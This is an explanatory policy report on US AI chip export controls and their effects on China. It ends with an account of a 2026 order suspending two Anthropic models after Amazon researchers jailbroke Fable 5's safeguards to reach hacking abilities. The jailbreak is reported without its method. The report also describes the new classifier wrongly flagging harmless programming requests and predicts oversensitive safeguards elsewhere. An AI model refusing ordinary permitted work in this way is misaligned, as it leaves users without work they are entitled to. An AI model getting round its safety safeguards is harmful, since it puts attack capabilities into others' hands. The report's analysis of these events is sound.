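A ban's benefit shrinks steadily as leakage rises, and the amount of leakage it can tolerate depends on its aim. A ban meant to halve the rival's supply can tolerate 40% leakage, but one meant to cut it by three-quarters can tolerate only 10%. If the aim is to stop the rival from completing even one 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run, the ban fails even without leakage. If the rival's own chips match the H100, it already makes roughly six times as many as it needs to finish that run in 90 days.

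The calculation should also include rented chips. If the rival smuggles in 150,000 chips, rents 300,000 abroad and has 200,000 other chips, it can use 650,000 in total. Ending all smuggling would reduce that to 500,000, while ending all rentals would reduce it to 350,000. An agency that measures its success by the number of chips it seizes might concentrate on smuggling, even though rentals supply twice as many chips.

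The real cases suggest that ordinary corporate purchases may be a larger danger than smuggling. The New York indictment fits Amodei's view that smuggling becomes hard to hide as it grows, since the alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion in purchases over two years and was discovered. But $12 billion in deals with one cloud company is much closer to the scale that Amodei thought the most powerful AI would require. A company that buys openly can leave its data centres in plain sight and only needs to conceal its owners or customers, or to operate where the law does not require checks on them.

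### When to repair a control and when to repeal it

Weak enforcement is a reason to repair a control if fixing a specific fault, at a reasonable cost, would let the control achieve its aim. For example, BIS created the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries by moving a requirement into a rule and then declining to enforce that rule, and a page of guidance resolved it. AsiaOne reports that the government's delay in replacing the Diffusion Rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. Because the government had left that route open, this is much stronger evidence of a serious administrative failure than evidence that chips are impossible to control.

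The replica servers are also a reason to repair the controls, since switching on a random sample or requesting signed replies from the chips would probably have exposed the replicas. The case for repair is less certain for rented computing power. Providers can identify a customer who signs a contract for thousands of chips, but may struggle to find out who is behind a chain of resellers. Whether the November rule works will depend on how often they can find out.

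Repeal makes more sense if even perfect enforcement would not achieve the control's aim, as in the example of the single training run, or if the necessary checks would do more harm to security than the control prevents. For instance, officials might be able to stop most chip diversion through Southeast Asia only by treating every local buyer as a suspect, which could push those countries towards Huawei. A narrower control on the largest clusters might then protect more computing power with less damage to diplomatic relations.

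Supporters of a failing control can always promise to repair it, so the promise needs a deadline and a measure of success that does not rely on catching smugglers. Officials could compare the number of chips a country has imported with the number its data centres have the power to run. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need 70 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. If imports far exceed what the data centres can power, some of the chips are probably in storage or somewhere else. Officials could do this every year for each of the five newly listed countries, and extend, narrow or drop the licence requirement accordingly.

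## What have the chip controls achieved, and at what cost?

Judging the chip controls requires estimating what China would be like without them, and people who disagree about the controls often disagree about that estimate.

The controls have worked if Chinese developers have less computing power than they would have had under free trade, even if they have far more than in 2022. If the controls pushed China to build so much extra chipmaking capacity that it ends up with more computing power than it would have had otherwise, or if they held back American chip design more than they held back China, they have backfired. A control could also work at first and backfire later, for example by leaving China short of chips until 2030 but better supplied afterwards.

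The quality of Chinese models alone cannot show whether the chip controls have worked. DeepSeek reportedly trained on H800 chips, which the 2022 rule allowed, so its success in January 2025 is weak evidence about a ban on such chips. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or train on the outputs of American models, and they might have built stronger models with free access to chips. If a Chinese model were weak, poor management could be the reason. A more useful approach is to trace the controls' intended effect from chips to total computing power to models.

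### China's supply of computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares Huawei's production with Nvidia's by converting each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total processing performance.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 (projected) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 (projected) | 880,000 | 23 million |

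By this measure Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The projection depends on how much memory Huawei can get from each supplier. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis give almost the same figure for 2025. They estimate 805,000 chips, up from 507,000 in 2024.

The controls explain much of this gap. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

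Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI expects about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Some of its recent growth therefore comes from gaps in the controls.

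Epoch AI has also estimated what China has built with its chips. On November 6, 2026, its *AI data centers* put Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, researchers dated each building from satellite images. Coloured blurs over the spinning fans of its cooling towers helped them judge whether it was running. They estimated from the cooling equipment that the site used 170 megawatts, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. They put the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

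Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger has 18% of that power but only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, so it gets about 40% as much computing from each unit of electricity. China can offset some of that disadvantage by building more power stations, but it would still need many more chips.

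The comparison covers only one site in each country. China may spread its chips more thinly, and its companies also rent computing power abroad. The national total is so uncertain that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that Washington has a credible secret estimate. Horinger is still large in absolute terms. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could finish a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in about five weeks. The controls have not stopped China from training large models, though they probably limit how many it can train and how many users it can serve.

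Imports could add computing power much faster than Huawei can. BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, but in mid-July a Commerce Department official said that deliveries were very limited, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Yet in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the shipments had stopped.

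At $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 60,000 H200s. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so one quarter's licensed sales gave China about three-quarters as much computing power as the Horinger site. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The controls' effect therefore depends heavily on licensing decisions, which officials can reverse in a day.

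### What Chinese companies report

Chinese developers themselves have complained of a chip shortage. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* described Chinese technology leaders as playing down hopes of overtaking the United States.

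A Huawei executive gave a more optimistic account in August 2025, saying that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both accounts could be biased, since developers can blame a shortage for disappointing results and Huawei wants customers to believe that its chips are good enough. Zhipu's decision to cap new sign-ups is better evidence than either claim, because turning away paying customers costs money.

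Developers are nevertheless using Chinese chips more. The chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's chief about Huawei's systems. DeepSeek has also been adapting its own software to Chinese chips. These efforts show that developers can manage without Nvidia, but not how much it costs them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

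### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026 tests. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and a statistical method borrowed from exam marking, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The same model seemed only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

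CAISI is part of the government that imposes the controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the questions were not public. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar split for open-weight models in general, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

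Caixin Global (2026) reported near parity instead, citing a 2.7% gap in Stanford's AI Index. The two findings are compatible because when all the leading models score close to the maximum on a test, several months of progress may add only a few points.

Skill at hacking bears more directly on security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tests in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint British and American test found Kimi K3, another Chinese model, well below the frontier.

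Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first broad chip controls, so it has no earlier period to compare them against. The lag has also not grown in step with the American advantage in chips. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called this "surprising", according to a summary by 4o4-ai. Chinese developers may be making up for scarce chips with better methods or by learning from American models. Benchmarks may also miss part of the difference, since Lambert finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores.

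The effect on models is therefore much less certain than the effect on chips. A steady lag could still mean the controls worked, because Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up. And when progress speeds up, a seven-month lag means a larger gap in ability.

### What American companies lost

The most careful estimate of the cost comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The paper examines what happens to American suppliers when BIS adds one of their Chinese customers to the Entity List or one of two similar lists. Its share-price sample covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. Within 20 days of a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than general market movements would predict. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value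 and all of them together about $130 billion.

The researchers also compared the accounts of affected suppliers with those of similar-sized firms in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. In the three years after a listing, affected suppliers had 8.6% less revenue and 6.6% fewer employees than the comparison implied they would otherwise have had. They dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that those customers would resell to listed ones. They did not make up for the losses with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their capital spending did not fall significantly, and the researchers did not report the effect on research budgets. The study is therefore good evidence that suppliers lost business, but much weaker evidence that they innovated less.

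Cremean cites a loss of $130 billion in connection with the October 2022 controls, but this study instead measured the listing of individual customers over 13 years. Most of the suppliers sold electronics or industrial machinery in ordinary markets, where a lost customer is hard to replace.

Nvidia's data-centre business has grown despite lost sales in China. In the quarter after Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, Geopolitechs reports. It sold about $650 million worth of H20s elsewhere, and its revenue from data-centre computing was 50% higher than a year before. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up 2.2% of it.

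While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia does not sell to China can go to someone else. IFP points out that the H200 competes with Nvidia's newer chips for the same memory, processors and packaging, so making it for China could leave American and allied buyers with fewer chips. The cost of the ban would rise if demand elsewhere weakened and Nvidia had chips left over.

Beijing has also discouraged purchases, so Washington did not cause all the lost sales. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, and Sacks said later that year that China was rejecting the H200. The slow deliveries in the first half of 2026 could reflect Chinese reluctance, the American licence conditions or both. Kress gave no reason for the halt in November, which came days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive and one day after the government released its rule on remote access.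 If Beijing would have kept Nvidia out anyway, lifting the controls would recover little revenue.

### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

China's push for self-reliance predates the controls, so either could explain Huawei's growth. Crosignani and colleagues also compared Chinese companies that BIS had listed with companies it had not, which helps separate the two causes because Beijing's self-reliance policy applied to both groups. After their listing, the listed companies formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than the others did, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American firms that already supplied them also earned more, especially firms from countries allied with the United States. The controls therefore seem to have sped up substitution.

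Suppose the controls caused all of Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. By a rough calculation, China would still have less computing power because of the controls if, without them, it would have bought more than 880,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia that year, or 3.8% of Nvidia's output.

China would very probably have had more computing power without the controls. IFP reported that three Chinese firms had ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s before the 2025 restriction. At $40,000 each, the same money would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s. This calculation leaves out China's smaller chip designers and assumes that Nvidia had the chips to sell. But it also greatly exaggerates how much the controls backfired, because it treats China's chip industry as a result of them when China had been building that industry since 2014.

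ITIF's warning that a ban hands Nvidia's customers to Huawei is more persuasive over the long run. A memory shortage keeps Huawei from making many more chips for those customers now, but their money can pay for new factories. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap before 2030, so losing these customers matters mainly to someone who expects a long contest.

### The satellite precedent

Critics of export controls often cite commercial satellites as a warning. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite aboard, and engineers from American companies helped investigate. Congress feared that their advice had also improved China's missiles. A law that took effect in March 1999 moved commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list, the State Department's export control list for weapons. Selling a satellite to a close ally then required the same kind of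 licence as exporting arms.

American manufacturers had well over half of the commercial satellite market in the late 1990s and about half or less by the middle of the next decade, although estimates vary with what analysts count. European manufacturers gained much of the share the Americans lost. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised a satellite with no American parts, so customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket without U.S. government approval. In 2013 Congress let the government relax the rules, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014, but exports to China remained banned.

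Other events also reduced the American share. Iridium and Globalstar ordered dozens of satellites from American companies in the 1990s, which made the share before 1999 unusually high, and then went bankrupt. The collapse in telecoms investment after 2000 hurt manufacturers everywhere, while European firms merged and had government support. Customers ordered only about 20 large satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could shift the shares. The figures after 2014 don't clearly show the effect of relaxing the rules, because SpaceX began building thousands of satellites for its own network. The satellite without American parts is better evidence than the market shares, because its maker designed it to avoid the American rules.

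The satellite precedent is evidence against controls that burden allies when an equivalent product is available elsewhere. It applies more to the 2025 diffusion framework than to a ban on selling advanced chips to China. European companies already made comparable satellites in 1999, but no foreign company can yet replace Nvidia's output. The comparison is closer for chipmaking equipment, where Washington claims authority over foreign machines that contain American parts. If it uses that authority too aggressively, foreign toolmakers will have a reason to build machines without those parts.

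### Why many critics of chip limits accept equipment limits

ASML is the only company that ships EUV machines, and it supplies 90% of immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of the older generation, according to a report by Fedasiuk and Torres for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). ITIF accepts equipment limits because China has few other suppliers, but it opposes chip bans on whole markets. Each machine also makes chips for years, so denying China a machine reduces its supply for longer than denying it a batch of chips. Equipment limits also make chip limits less likely to backfire, as CSET argued before the 2022 controls.

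Equipment limits are expensive, however. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, nearly $12 billion. That is a far larger share than Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in late 2026. American toolmakers lose business as well, but ASML, a Dutch company, would bear much of the cost of further lithography limits, which may make them easier for American critics to accept. The stronger reason critics treat equipment limits differently from chip bans is that equipment limits have a larger and better documented effect. Epoch AI's figures on transistor density link Huawei's weaker chips to the missing EUV machines, whereas nobody can show as directly how a given chip ban affected Chinese models.

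Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the older machines have become a serious gap in the controls. An immersion DUV machine cannot print the finest features in one exposure, but a chipmaker can expose the most critical layers two to four times. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way by 2022, though the method wastes time and silicon. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than that of TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan, and that as few as 20% of SMIC's chips may work.

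Their estimate starts from the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024, about 70% of which, or some 90, went to Chinese buyers. Each machine can make up to 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. Even with the repeated exposures, AEI concludes, those 90 machines could process several million wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips, with many chips on each wafer. Huawei's target for 2026 was only 1.6 million processor dies. Fedasiuk and Torres want limits on servicing, which the machines need about every six months. They also want officials to base controls on what the machines can produce instead of what buyers say they will make.

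The same figures suggest that tighter limits on older lithography would do little at first. If the machines in China can already process far more wafers than Huawei needs, lithography is not limiting its production now. Epoch AI identifies memory as the main constraint and expects it to ease by about 2028, as Chinese memory makers expand. Lithography limits would matter more after that, especially if machines already in China had begun to fail for lack of service. But by then China may have replacements, since SMIC has been testing a Chinese-made immersion machine. Allied governments may be willing to make only one large concession, and for the next two years limits on the equipment that makes high-bandwidth memory would probably restrain Huawei more than limits on lithography.

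## What did the 2026 order against two Anthropic models show?

Limits on chips and chipmaking machines take months or years to have an effect. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used the same body of law to cut off all users worldwide from two Anthropic models within hours. It lifted the control 18 days later, after the administration and Anthropic had given conflicting accounts of why it was needed.

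### From the letter to the restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added strong protections against its use in hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

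Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else.

At 5:21 p.m. the next day, a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not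 reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable remained and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. A third letter, dated June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

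Anthropic had made concessions by then. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on June 13, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that officials asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they imposed the control "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks denied that the control was connected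 to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce it.

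Anthropic has an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who heads the consultancy Luta Security, also read the Amazon report and found nothing in it to justify an export control. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department.

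The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company began by insisting that the issue wasn't real, while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve it. Both could be describing the same conversation, since a company may dispute a finding, offer to discuss it and still decline to take its product down.

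Officials may have had another reason for the order. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If Chinese access was the main concern, the severity of the jailbreak matters less, and it is easier to see why the order covered Mythos as well as Fable.

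In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick which technical evaluations supported the order, whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and when they first told Anthropic of their concerns. Neither Amazon's report nor any government assessment behind the order appears to be public, so outsiders still can't answer these questions. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by calling it a supply chain risk. Critics who suspect a grudge behind the order can cite that ruling, but it concerned another department and another law.

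### Was using the model an export?

Commerce had to show that it had the power to control these models, and that letting someone use them counted as exporting them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds difficulties with both claims.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the BIS regulations, covers items that might serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The second, section 4817 of ECRA, includes the power to impose interim controls. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that section's interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it didn't have to. BIS has often sent is-informed letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's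 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Even if Commerce could control the models, it is unclear what Anthropic exported when a foreigner used one. There are three candidates.

- **The weights.** Sending these abroad would probably be an export, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so this theory covers only the foreign employees who handle them.
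- **The outputs.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer, and most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with controlled items.
- **Access to the running model.** The order depended on this theory, because only this one covers every foreign user whatever they ask.

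The access theory applies to a foreigner inside the United States only if using Fable counts as a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees its answers but not its weights, design or code. The closest comparison is cloud computing, which BIS had long treated as a service outside its regulations.

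The government could answer that a model's replies do reveal something, because a developer can collect a huge number of them and train another model to imitate them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do it to its models. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it through laborious work, yet BIS excludes object code from its deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

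That comparison may understate the government's case, since distillation copies much of what makes a model valuable and companies already do it at scale. But distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the risk could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use. It is a poor reason to cut off a French accountant who asks ten questions a day.

The argument that the regulations exempt Fable as software widely available to the public also has a weakness, though Harvard Law Review considers it plausible. If access to Fable does not give customers the software, it is hard to see how Anthropic published the software by selling that access.

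Other laws are no better suited. The Treasury Department already uses sanctions law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the problem to a system designed for things that cross borders, while an AI company keeps its model in the country and sells only access to it.

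Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under ECRA and the emergency powers act. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. It might dismiss the case as moot unless Legion can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again.

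Legion might not have won. Rozenshtein found the legal basis at least plausible on its face, and Forecast International warned in *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) that courts give the government much leeway on national security. The November rule on remote access also leaves the question open, because it concerns chips in data centres, not the use of a model.

### Threat, availability and enforceability

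The order looks different for each of the two models. Mythos 5 could contribute a great deal to a serious attack. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Foreign alternatives were clearly weaker. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of China's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most severe outcome, on about 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

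The evidence against Fable 5 was much weaker, since other models could do everything that Amazon's researchers had reportedly got it to do. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but nobody had reported one for Fable by June 30.

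So the model that posed the larger threat was already closed to the public, and no one had shown that the public one gave attackers anything new. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, also points out that the government placed no similar control on GPT-5.5. If the reported abilities were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing Fable, officials needed a reason for not restricting the others. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos might be one, but it would not explain the restrictions on Fable.

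Anthropic could easily enforce a shutdown, but not the rule Lutnick had written. As R Street explains, customers open an account with an email address, without stating their nationality, and can disguise their location with a virtual private network. An American could also lawfully ask Fable a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. The June 26 exemption was far more practical because it named organisations. Anthropic knows which organisations it serves, and no longer had to ask about each employee's nationality.

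### What the order took from defenders

On the weekend after the shutdown, Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, and that attackers could get the same abilities from other models.

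The signatories' expertise deserves considerable weight, though Moussouris says the others had not read the Amazon report. Their two main arguments are also in tension. Defenders could have switched to other models and lost little if those models were just as good, but if Fable and Mythos were much better, keeping them from attackers had some value.

A fairer test compares how much attackers and defenders each lose after switching to the next best tool. For Fable, both sides probably lost little hacking ability, because its safeguards already blocked most security work and other models could do the rest. For Mythos 5, the losses fell mainly on defenders, because its authorised users were vetted organisations doing defensive work and no other model they could readily buy was as good, while attackers had no authorised access to lose. By this test, the order did the most harm where it covered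 Mythos, unless an adversary had already gained access.

Figures from Mozilla suggest how much defenders lost. Raffi Krikorian, its chief technology officer, writes that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that an earlier version of Mythos had found (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97, about 6%. Defenders elsewhere therefore had a long list of known flaws to work through, and two weeks without the best tool for finding more may have hurt them less than the open letter implied. A year-long ban would have done more harm, particularly since the models also help write the patches.

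Some of the harm has outlasted the order. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming. These requests then go to the older Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they depend on the public model, which has become less useful to them. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar orders. Researchers could test this prediction by giving successive models the same ordinary security tasks and counting refusals.

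### Allies and narrower options

Allied governments learned that they could lose a model without warning. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. At the G7 summit that month, governments discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve.

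The order also undercut the administration's programme for selling American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off all foreign use of the best models had made the programme's strategy irrelevant (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off. Even if it is, foreign buyers now have to plan for another shutdown and bear the cost of doing so.

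Several narrower measures were available:

- Officials could have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start. Rozenshtein warned that the order might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
- They could have left Mythos 5 with its vetted users while Anthropic worked on Fable.
- If they feared Chinese access, they could have ordered Anthropic to close suspect accounts and audit the rest.
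- If they thought the jailbreak was dangerous in anyone's hands, they could have asked for a short pause covering all users, Americans included.

After 14 days, Lutnick's second letter adopted the first two of these options. That is fairly strong evidence that the original order was broader than necessary, although officials may have learned something in the meantime that made the exemptions safe. The last option is close to what Sacks says the administration requested before it turned to export controls.

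### The best case for the order

On a Thursday, Amazon warned officials that someone had broken through the safeguards on an Anthropic model. Anthropic had called the unrestricted version of that model too dangerous for the public. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had some reason not to raise a false alarm. Officials may also have had intelligence about Chinese access. They could not know how far the jailbreak went, and an attacker might find out before they did.

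Wrongly suspending a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available. A company can switch a model back on, but nobody can undo a break-in at a power company or recall data that a rival has used to train an imitation. That difference can make it sensible to act on incomplete evidence. The United States had no AI statute that let officials order a pause, whereas an is-informed letter could take effect the same day. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern (Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). Krikorian, who opposed the shutdown, was inclined to believe the people who had seen the security briefings and accepted that the shutdown provided "friction and time".

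This is a good argument for pausing Fable for a few days. It weakens as officials get more time to examine the evidence, and Fable was unavailable for more than two weeks. It doesn't explain why Mythos users lost access too, unless the suspicion about China was well founded. It also doesn't explain why Lutnick gave Anthropic no written reason, since engineers can fix a flaw faster when they know what it is.

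The order's benefits are hard to measure. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, blocking it added little security. Anthropic's promise of earlier government testing could matter more, but the company had already worked with federal agencies on such testing for nearly two years, so some of that cooperation would probably have happened without the order.

### How governments repaired the control on intrusion software

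Defenders had objected to a similar control a decade earlier. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added rules on "intrusion software". The drafters wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance systems to repressive governments. Just Security cited the example of FinFisher, a product marketed to secret police for planting spyware on people's computers, and reported that the drafters did not mean to restrict security researchers' tools.

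The wording was broader than that, covering products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it. If a researcher in Texas discovered how to break into a German company's product, writing to tell the company might require a licence, because the explanation that helps the company fix the flaw could also help someone develop intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the control implicitly reached software flaws and the methods of exploiting them, which governments had not regulated before.

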